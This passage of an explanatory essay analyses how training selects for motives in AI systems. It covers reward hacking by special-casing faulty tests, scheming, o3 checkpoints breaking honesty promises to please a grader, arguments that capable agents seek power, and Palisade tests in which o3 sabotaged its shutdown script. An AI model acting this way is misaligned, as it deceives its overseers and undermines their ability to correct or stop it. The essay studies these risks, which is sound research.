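| Animals | 0.2 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Models trained in very different ways | 1 | 10 | 15.4 |
| Light fine-tunes of one model | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Exact copies of one model | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the candidate models vary as much as the animals do, perfect inheritance makes the response to selection five times as large as in the animals. But if all the candidates are light fine-tunes of one model, they hardly differ, and the response is only half as large as in the animals. Once a developer has chosen and copied one candidate, further progress depends on new variation from different data, rewards or designs.

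The same limit applies to harmful traits. If a popular base model tended to resist being shut down, every exact copy would too, and so would many of its fine-tuned descendants, probably. If a developer tested ten descendants and found the tendency in all of them, choosing the best one would not remove it. The developer would have to train against it or start from a different base model.

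## What motives does reinforcement learning select for?

Training against a harmful tendency changes what a model does, but the motive behind the behaviour may survive, because different motives can lead to the same behaviour. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the *behavioral selection model* for reasoning about this problem. They treat an AI's motives as the result of a selection process and ask which motives cause behaviour that the process keeps.

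The model is about *cognitive patterns*, pieces of an AI's internal processing that affect its choices. A pattern can be as narrow as a habit of checking for empty inputs or as broad as a desire for high scores. It gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it or developers to deploy the AI that contains it. Saying that a pattern "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it steers the AI's choices towards that outcome.

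### A coding agent's chain of causes

Mallen and Shlegeris draw the process as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Take a coding agent whose reward depends on how many tests its code passes and on the score it gets from a *reward model*, a second AI that predicts how people would judge the work. The chain runs roughly as follows:

1. A cognitive pattern leads the agent to write certain code and to describe it in a certain way.
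2. The code passes some of the tests, and the reward model scores the answer.
3. These two results add up to the reward.
4. Training strengthens the patterns that led to above-average reward.
5. Developers deploy the finished agent, and the strengthened patterns influence what it does in use.
6. That influence has further effects, such as access to money, computers or people.

An AI can aim at any point in this chain. A *fitness-seeker* aims at reward or deployment (steps 3 to 5). A *schemer* aims at something further along, such as long-term power, and scores well in training as a means to it. An AI can also have a mixture of narrower drives aimed at things near the start, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a *kludge*. It might have one drive to make tests pass and another to say what users like to hear.

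All of these motives can produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose the reward is the share of tests passed plus a reward-model score between 0 and 1. On an ordinary task, correct code passes every test and the reward model gives it 0.9, for a total of 1.9. On another task, one of five tests is faulty and rejects correct code. An agent that writes correct code anyway and reports the fault passes four tests and gets only 0.7 from the reward model because the work looks unfinished, for a total of 1.5. An agent that adds a special case just to pass the faulty test still gets 1.9.

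| Motive | What the agent does about the faulty test | Reward on the ordinary task | Reward on the faulty task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Adds a special case, because that scores well | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | Adds a special case, because scoring well leads to power later | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Mixture of drives | Adds a special case, because it has a drive to make tests pass | 1.9 | 1.9 |
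| Doing the task well | Writes correct code and reports the fault | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The agent that wants only to do the task well is at a disadvantage whenever the reward favours something other than good work. If 5% of tasks have a faulty test, it averages 1.88 while the others average 1.90. Even this small gap can compound. Suppose two patterns begin with equal influence, and each one's influence grows in proportion to its average reward, as a type's share of a population does in the Price equation. The pattern for doing the task well has about 26% of the influence after 100 rounds and about 0.5% after 500. Real training is messier. For instance, an agent that never happens to try a special case never gets rewarded for one. With no faulty tests, all four motives would earn the same reward, and training would not favour any of them.

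Developers can reduce the disadvantage by fixing the tests or by using *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training to exploit any flaws it finds in the scoring. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) explains that the best-scoring behaviour is then compatible with doing what the developers ask, so obedience doesn't lower a model's score. The method relies on the model no longer exploiting such flaws once the instruction is removed.

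### What different fitness-seekers want

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen divides fitness-seekers by what exactly they pursue. A *reward-seeker* wants a high reward on the current *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. Another kind wants only a high *return* on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

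Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode then has the same return, and an agent that cares about return behaves just like a reward-seeker. If different actions earn different rewards, the two agents can behave differently, because an action that raises its own return may lower the reward for the rest of the episode.

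A *deployment influence-seeker* wants to be the one doing the work after deployment, even if it has to give up reward. Redwood Research describes "honest tests" that could distinguish it from a reward-seeker. In these tests, developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own reward inside an isolated system. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should accept, even if it expects to be discarded afterwards. An influence-seeker should decline, because accepting would expose it.

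### Telling motives apart by changing beliefs

If different motives produce the same behaviour whenever the reward is correct, ordinary test scores cannot distinguish them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed this by changing what models believed about the *grader*, the automated process that scores their work. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

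The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one behaviour, while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. A reward-seeker should do what the grader prefers in both cases. The researchers had to set the authorities against each other because, in earlier trials that changed only one authority's preference, models inferred that the others shared it.

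Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
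|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents instead described a conflict between the preferences of users and those of OpenAI's leadership, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training.

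This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking, at least in one model on tasks of this kind. A model with a mixture of drives but no concept of a grader would not have responded so strongly to false information about one. But as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, the method cannot distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, because both change their behaviour to suit the grader while they are being graded. The result also comes from unfinished versions of o3, which may differ from the model OpenAI released after safety training.

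### What decides between equally fit motives?

When several motives score equally well, something other than reward must decide which one a model ends up with.

Training may favour a single broad goal because it is simpler than a mixture of drives. Every task can reinforce a desire to score well, whereas only tasks with tests reinforce a drive to make tests pass. Redwood Research suggests that this gives both fitness-seekers and schemers an advantage over mixtures. But a mixture can develop one drive at a time, since each improves the score on some tasks, and the model does not need to understand how it is trained.

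Pressure for speed works against schemers, because a schemer has to work out that scoring well serves its long-term goal and keep checking whether the time has come to do something else. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs would fake good behaviour in training to gain power, Carlsmith (2023) guesses that this extra reasoning hurts a schemer substantially more than its simpler goal helps. The simpler goal saves little, because any capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values, whether or not they guide it. Developers could increase the schemer's disadvantage by giving models less time to think. According to Redwood Research, reasoning that is never needed in training might also gradually disappear. A schemer could then forget why it wanted to be selected and become an influence-seeker.

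Pretraining determines which motives reinforcement learning can strengthen. Pretraining text discusses rewards, graders and badly behaved AIs, so a language model has already learned the idea of seeking reward before reinforcement learning begins. The text also contains many descriptions of people who do their work conscientiously, which may make the intended motive easier to reinforce too.

The motives a model ends up with also depend on the order in which it learns things. Until a model understands that it is in training, it has no reason to score well for the sake of a long-term goal, so training weakens the goal whenever pursuing it lowers the reward. If the goal survives until the model does understand its situation, the model may start scoring well to protect the goal, and training then no longer selects against it. A model that already wants to do its tasks well is harder to turn into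 a schemer, because gradient descent would have to make that change in small steps that each improve the reward.

Carlsmith also doubts that a schemer could reliably protect its goal. Training keeps adjusting the weights even when the model scores well. If almost any long-term goal leads to the same behaviour, one such goal could drift into another without affecting the reward. A model that expected this would have less to gain from scheming.

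### Are there more ways to be a schemer?

Carlsmith's main reason for concern about scheming is a *counting argument*. If scoring well in training is a good way to gain power later, almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to score well, whether it wants to fill the world with paperclips or prove as many theorems as possible. The goals that make a non-schemer score well are much more specific. Since so many more goals lead to scheming, training might well produce one of them. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has been through standard training on long, realistic tasks.

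Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They take the case of a network trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit all the training examples is

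19,999^99,999,008

Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to most other problems. Real networks still learn to add, because ordinary training doesn't select among the functions at random. Networks are also capable of learning the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalise well.

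Counting also requires a way of deciding what to count. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The probability is undefined until we know how the chord is drawn. Similarly, we can learn little from the number of possible goals unless we know how training produces goals.

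Defenders of the counting argument answer that it should weight goals by simplicity instead of treating them all as equal. If a network is described by 20 binary digits and a simple function uses 5 of them, the other 15 can take any values, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 descriptions produce that function. A function that uses 10 digits has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This weighting implies that networks should generalise, because simple patterns like addition account for many more of the descriptions. That answers the comparison with addition, but the argument now depends mostly on simplicity. Concluding that schemers are likely requires evidence that scheming is easy for networks to learn, which counting goals cannot provide.

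Evidence about what networks learn easily is mixed. In a well-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that was supposed to collect a coin in a video game learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, even though countless stranger goals would also have fitted the new episodes. But a schemer, unlike the game agent, could understand that it was in training. It would collect the coin wherever the developers put it, so more varied training would not necessarily expose it.

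Belrose and Pope also question whether a model has a goal at all, apart from its patterns of behaviour. They recall Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. If the dots in the frog's world are nearly always flies, they argue, the difference hardly matters in practice. It does matter if the world changes, as it did in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues. Once the grader's criteria appeared to differ from what the developers wanted, models that might have behaved identically before behaved differently. Someone who thinks goals are only patterns of behaviour can accept that result, since it is a difference in behaviour.

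Belrose and Pope end by putting the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to counting cannot justify so low a figure, because showing that an argument for scheming is bad does not show that scheming is unlikely. They do offer some direct evidence, such as that networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. That evidence is weaker for models that write out their reasoning step by step. Carlsmith adds that the essay omits two of his arguments, which concern the path training takes rather than the number of possible goals. In one, a model happens to acquire a long-term goal before it understands its training. In the other, gradient descent gives the model a schemer's goal because that is the nearest goal that earns maximum reward. The gap between 25% and 0.1% comes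 mostly from different assumptions about how networks learn, which experiments might eventually settle.

### Does a model trained on reward want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Alex Turner (2022) argued that an AI trained by reinforcement learning need not want reward, even though the algorithm maximises it. Reward is a signal that changes the model, or in his words, it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot is rewarded for picking up rubbish, training strengthens whatever the robot was doing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. The robot can end up with a drive to pick up rubbish without ever thinking about reward.

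In the behavioral selection model's terms, Turner expected a mixture of drives. He also distinguishes two behaviours that people call reward hacking. In the first, a model writes special cases to pass a test, which is an unintended way to score well and may be a habit. In the second, a model pursues reward for its own sake, preferring to overwrite its own reward signal rather than complete the task. Turner's claim was only about the second behaviour, so the many reports of the first do not refute it.

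He has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that a system could not come to value reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. Language models do know, thanks to pretraining, and Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doubts that it will arise spontaneously as a model's main goal. Others think that his original claim was too broad. The writer known as Gwern has argued that reward really is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*

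The o3 results are evidence against a purely habit-based explanation, because a habit of finishing tasks would not weaken when the model learned that graders reward honesty. But they do not refute Turner's central claim, because the models did what they thought the grader wanted, which is different from trying to seize control of the reward.

### Reflection after training

The behavioral selection model explains an AI's motives by the rewards and choices that produced them. Critics objected that an AI capable of thinking about its own goals might change them. Mallen agreed in 2026, and wrote that reflection and deliberation could even be the main cause of AI motives. Much of what people want comes from their culture rather than from natural selection, and he expects something similar for AIs once they can work coherently for long enough to influence one another.

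Reward-seekers may be especially prone to such change. Suppose one works on a long project after deployment and finds convincing evidence that nobody is scoring it. It might act as though it were still in training, or follow some weaker drive. Or it might ask itself what it really wants, with unpredictable results. Redwood Research argues that long-term goals would tend to prevail in this process. An agent with a plan for the next 20 years has a reason to recruit others, which it could do through shared notes or memory files, while an agent that wants a high reward now has no reason to pass that desire on. So even if training never selected for an ambitious goal, one could spread after a single copy of the model adopted it.

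This is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the effect of reward on behaviour. It also makes the model's predictions less reliable the longer an AI works without further training.

### Which motives lead to power-seeking?

Most motives that earn a high reward do not require an AI to seek power:

| Motive | Does it imply power-seeking? |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Yes, because the AI scores well in order to gain power |
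| Seeking influence in deployment | Partly, because the AI tries to avoid removal but may not care about the distant future |
| Seeking reward | Only if taking power is the best way to secure the reward |
| Mixture of drives | Only if one of the drives is for power or resources |
| Doing the task well | No, because the AI has no use for power beyond what the task requires |

The risk from a reward-seeker depends largely on the length of the episode. An AI that gets its reward after fixing one bug has little time to take over anything, and a developer can easily satisfy it by giving it a high score. An AI that treats months of work as a single episode has more time and more to gain. Reward-seeking copies of a model also have no common goal, so one copy would report another's misconduct if that earned it a reward. Redwood Research nevertheless expects reward-seekers to become dangerous if they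 grow capable enough, because taking control might then be a more reliable way to secure a reward than trusting people to provide it.

Developers' reactions could also favour the motives at the top of the table. Reward-seekers are relatively easy to notice, because they care about the present episode and have little reason to be patient. If developers keep training away the misconduct they find, the motives most likely to survive are those that lead an AI to hide its misconduct. Influence-seekers and schemers would hide it, as would a reward-seeker that had learned to distrust honest tests. An AI that wanted to do its tasks well would pass the same tests without hiding anything, but faulty rewards may have weakened that motive before the tests began.

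The behavioral selection model therefore supports only a weak form of the power-seeking claim. It predicts that reinforcement learning selects for scoring well, including by unintended means where the rewards are faulty. Whether an AI system does this in pursuit of power depends on which of the motives that score equally well it learned, and the reward alone cannot determine that.

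## Does seeking power come with being capable?

Even if reward doesn't determine a model's motive, power-seeking could spread because it is linked to a trait that training favours. Capability is the obvious candidate. Developers could then produce power-seeking as a by-product of selecting for capability, without rewarding an AI for gaining power.

### How selection on one trait changes another

Biologists predict such side effects with a version of the breeder's equation that covers several traits at once:

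Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly, with the other traits held constant. G is a table of the heritable variance of each trait and the heritable covariance of each pair of traits. The covariance is positive if individuals that are high in one trait tend to be high in the other.

Suppose capability and power-seeking each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.3. If developers select for capability with a strength of 0.5 and ignore power-seeking, capability rises by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and power-seeking still rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

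Developers could cancel the side effect by selecting against power-seeking with a strength of 0.15. The change in power-seeking would then be 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. But because the two traits are linked, this would also reduce the gain in capability from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.455, a loss of 9%.

That remedy requires a trait that developers can measure. Suppose they can only select against a score on a power-seeking test. The score also has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with capability, but its covariance with real power-seeking is only 0.5. Selecting against the score with a strength of 0.15 keeps the average score where it was, while real power-seeking rises by 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075:

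| What developers select | Change in capability | Change in test score | Change in real power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Capability, and against real power-seeking | 0.455 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Capability, and against the test score | 0.455 | 0 | 0.075 |

In the last row the developers would see no problem, because their test shows no change.

These numbers are all illustrative. If the covariance were zero, selection for capability would not change power-seeking, and if it were −0.3, selection would reduce power-seeking by 0.15. So the argument depends on the sign and size of this covariance, which is one entry in G.

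### What came with the guppies' larger brains

Guppies bred for brain size show that such side effects occur and are hard to predict. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) examined males from the third generation of the breeding lines. Large-brained males had genitalia 4.0% longer and tails 3.8% longer than small-brained males, and their iridescent patches covered 31.8% more area. Their orange spots were also larger, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Black spots, testes and sperm counts did not differ significantly.

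The expensive tissue hypothesis suggests the opposite result, because bright colours and long fins also take energy to produce. The hypothesis fitted the guppies' smaller guts but not these traits.

Kotrschal and colleagues could only speculate about the cause. The same genes might affect both brains and sexual traits, or separate genes might lie close together on a chromosome and so be inherited together. Large-brained males might also be in better general condition, which would improve their colours. They were in better condition than small-brained males when living in groups, but not when living in pairs.

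Whether such a link can be broken depends on its cause. Breeders can eventually separate two traits that come from neighbouring genes, but not two traits that come from the same gene. Similarly, if capable AI models sought power only because one flawed training method produced both traits, a better method could remove the link. But if seeking power were part of what made the models capable, removing it would always reduce their capability.

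### Why power helps with so many goals

The best-known reason to expect a link in AI is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will find the same intermediate goals useful. Stephen Omohundro proposed it in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. An AI that fetches coffee and one that proves theorems both fail if someone switches them off first. Both may do better with more money, information or computing power. Both also have a reason to stop anyone from changing their goals, since an AI that no longer wants to prove theorems will probably prove fewer.

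In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) considers the objection that people seek power because evolution often selected for it directly, and that AI has no such history. He replies that power is useful for pursuing objectives whatever process produced them, so this argument does not depend on a comparison with human ambition.

To gain power as a means to its goal, an agent must be able to work out that, for example, extra servers would help with its task, and must be able to get them. A weak model with an ambitious goal may do neither. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts a positive covariance between capability and power-seeking, but only among systems that pursue goals that more power would help them achieve.

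### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this idea into a theorem. It describes an agent's world as a finite set of states, each with a reward. At every step the agent takes an action that leads to another state. An *optimal* agent chooses the actions that earn the most reward in the long run.

An agent might have to choose between shutting down and staying on. Shutting down leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others and remain in the one it chooses. If the reward of each outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal in three cases out of four.

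Counting gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Six of them give the top reward to shutdown, and the other 18 give it to an outcome the agent can reach by staying on.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the reward that an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

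V*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent collects from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ at each step. Subtracting R(s), the reward of s, leaves only future rewards, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only receive the reward of that one outcome. Staying on has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws.

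The theorem itself does not need independent rewards. It applies to any reward function and concerns all the ways of reassigning that function's rewards among the states. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. In the example, swapping the shutdown reward with that of one of the other three outcomes turns any assignment that makes shutdown best into one that makes staying on best.

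Power in this sense means having options, which is much less than control over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others if they care enough about the future, but they write that they do not yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower anyone else. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

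They acknowledge another limit that matters more for AI development. The theorem counts every reassignment of rewards equally, whereas designers usually try to specify a good reward. The figure of three in four would therefore be the chance that a trained model resists shutdown only if training assigned goals at random, with every reassignment equally likely.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

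Real models are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with *retargetability*. A decision-making process is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the goal a developer gives it, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

Their example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three endings: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. If the endings have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, two of the six possible orders make death the best ending and four make a fruit the best. More generally, suppose n different swaps each turn any setting that leads to death into one that leads to survival, and no two of the results are the same. Then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

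This covers far more systems than the original theorem, perhaps too many to be informative about motives. A program that picks one of the three endings at random also satisfies the condition. It has no motives, but it survives two times in three because two of the endings involve survival. A program that always walks into the ghost does not satisfy the condition, since no setting changes its choice. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful. This is plausible, because developers want methods they can direct towards many tasks. But if developers can direct a method towards almost anything, they can also direct it towards accepting shutdown.

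Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider the effect of training more directly. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end, for example, the set includes both rewarding the agent for reaching the coin and rewarding it for reaching the end. They assume the agent learns one goal from this set at random, then place it in a new situation where it can shut down or continue.

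The agent never visited the states in this new situation during training, so changing their rewards makes no difference to how it behaved then. A goal that favours shutdown therefore remains compatible with training after its rewards in the new states are swapped.

Suppose shutdown brings a reward of 50 once, while another state brings a reward of 3 on each visit. If the agent stays in that state and γ is 0.9, its discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so staying is worth 30 and shutdown is better. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 3 and staying worth 500. If the agent can keep returning to n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals then lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is three in four when n is 3.

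The proof relies on six assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list openly:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent gives future rewards nearly as much weight as present ones.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

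The argument depends mostly on the second and last assumptions, which together imply that training reveals nothing about how the agent values anything in the new situation. But neural networks do not learn a separate value for each state. If a model has learned to stop on request in hundreds of different offices, the same weights will produce its response in a factory. That response may be wrong, as it was for the agent that ran past the coin, but it will not be random. Belrose and Pope's reply to the counting argument for scheming applies here too.

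### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the debate often runs together three claims of increasing strength:

| Claim | What it means for power |
|---|---|
| Goal realization | Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals |
| Goal pursuit | A wide range of agents would probably pursue power |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | They would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded |

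The step from the first claim to the second can fail because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The step to the third claim is even larger, since most people want some money and influence but very few want to rule the world.

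He targets the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and that argument depends on the third claim. The power-seeking claim depends only on something like the second. A coding agent that keeps ten servers it doesn't need is seeking power, even though it threatens nobody's survival.

This difference affects Thorstad's first objection to the theorem, which is that a tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why a dangerous AI is hard to stop, but not why an AI would want to disempower humanity. The objection is sound against the argument for catastrophe, but weaker against the power-seeking claim, because avoiding shutdown is already a form of self-preservation.

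In his next and more damaging objection, he adds an imaginary region called Dreamland to the agent's world. It contains many linked states. Once there, the agent can never leave and can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. With 12 such states in the earlier example, the agent has 16 possible final outcomes. If their rewards are independent, the best outcome is in Dreamland in 12 cases out of 16, staying in the ordinary world in three and shutdown in one. Developers could then apparently make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

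A sensible agent would presumably see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, and would value Dreamland as a whole about as much as being shut down. But then the number of states doesn't predict what the agent will choose. If the 12 Dreamland states can amount to one option, the three outcomes of staying on might too. The result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, much as the answer to Bertrand's paradox depends on how one chooses a random chord.

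Thorstad also denies that we can learn much about a particular agent by considering what it would do if its values were rearranged. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, more arrangements of his values favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. That likelihood depends on how his upbringing formed his values, and the equivalent for an AI is training.

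He is less convincing when he argues that modern language models will understand their instructions too well to make catastrophic mistakes. He cites a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o declined to give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it is poor evidence of how an agent would act on a long task with a reward at stake. o3 could presumably explain why promises matter, yet versions of it broke a promise of honesty when they believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

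The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a related conclusion from a different analysis. He accepts that some intermediate goals are convergent, including keeping options open, but does not count power-seeking among them. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering people might even close off options, because it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow also warns against defining "power" in a way that makes it useful by definition. If it means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, it is useful to everyone, but we learn nothing from that about what an AI will do.

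### How much of the idea survives?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper with a partial defence. He uses decision trees instead of the rewards and repeated states of reinforcement learning. In these trees, an agent makes choices, chance events occur, and each path ends in a final outcome. He defines an agent's power at any point as the range of *lotteries* open to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

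He draws an agent's values at random to represent ignorance about what it wants. Every outcome is equally likely to receive a given value, no pattern of values is ruled out, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others. The agent then maximises its *expected utility*, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

If one choice offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to take it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it. Survival is usually the first kind of choice, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing.

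Such an agent will also take risks for power. Suppose its present position is worth 0.6 to it, a more powerful one would be worth 0.8, and a failed attempt would be worth 0. Trying is worthwhile when (1 − p) × 0.8 > 0.6, where p is the chance of failure, so the agent will accept any chance of failure below 25%.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, however, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can then predict what random agents will do. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, an agent can either eliminate one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Which is better depends on what the agent is like:

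| Agent's values | Eliminate one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the one thing it dislikes, and the second wants the best chance of the one thing it likes. No single ranking of the two kinds of control by power would predict both choices.

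The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than that, and almost the same is true of near-absolute power. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to agents with a good chance of near-total control than to agents with many rivals, for whom grabbing power is risky and means giving up other things.

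The covariance between capability and power-seeking could therefore be close to zero among weak systems, because their attempts to gain power would mostly fail and they would have little reason to try. It could grow as systems became able to succeed. A developer who found no link among today's models could not assume that the same entry in G would stay near zero for later ones.

On Tarsney's account, an agent need not gain power at other people's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and none will give way.

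### Does training draw goals at random?

Each of these results assumes some kind of random draw, but Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems are close to random.

Training differs from drawing goals at random in ways that could weaken or strengthen the link between capability and power-seeking. Pretraining text is full of people who want money and influence, but also of people who condemn those who grab them. Developers can penalise an agent for taking resources it doesn't need. But an agent trained on long projects may score better when it secures extra computing time early or prevents others from interrupting it. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen those habits directly, and the link could be stronger than it would be with random goals.

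*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would also reinforce power-seeking goals through scheming, because an AI that behaved well to avoid penalties would earn high reward. But this argument assumes that the AI already has such a goal.

Carlsmith allows that it may not be very hard to train advanced systems not to seek power in unintended ways if developers make an active effort, which had no counterpart in evolution. He still expects systems that plan strategically towards flawed objectives to have some incentive to seek power by default. Both views can hold, because the covariance in the equation may be positive while developers select against power-seeking strongly enough to cancel its effect, provided that they can measure the trait.

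The kind of goal an agent has probably matters more than the number of possible goals. An agent with a small, finite goal has little use for extra power, just as a reward-seeker is less dangerous when its episodes are short. But an agent whose goal has no stopping point, such as maximising a company's profit, can nearly always use more power. Selection for capability on short, well-defined tasks might therefore produce very little power-seeking, while selection on long, open-ended tasks could produce much more.

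Developers could test this by training many models, varying the length and open-endedness of the tasks from model to model, and then comparing equally capable ones. They would give each model test tasks where it could take more resources or access than it needed without affecting its score. If models trained on open-ended tasks took more, the difference would be due to the type of task. If the more capable models among those trained on the same type of task also took more, that would be evidence of a link with capability, and the size of the link would be a first estimate of the covariance, which the theorems cannot provide.

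## Do trained models act to preserve themselves?

Most of the evidence on self-preservation comes from tests in which researchers threaten a finished model with shutdown or replacement and record what it does. These tests can show that a model resists, but researchers can't tell whether training caused the resistance unless they also test the model as it was before that training. Very few studies make this comparison, and their results conflict.

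### Shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known tests. A model works through a series of mathematics problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it receives a message that the next use of the command will start a script that shuts it down. The model can let this happen or interfere with the script and carry on. In the first trials, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to comply. It still did so in 7 of 100 runs when its instructions included "allow yourself to be shut down", as Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time.

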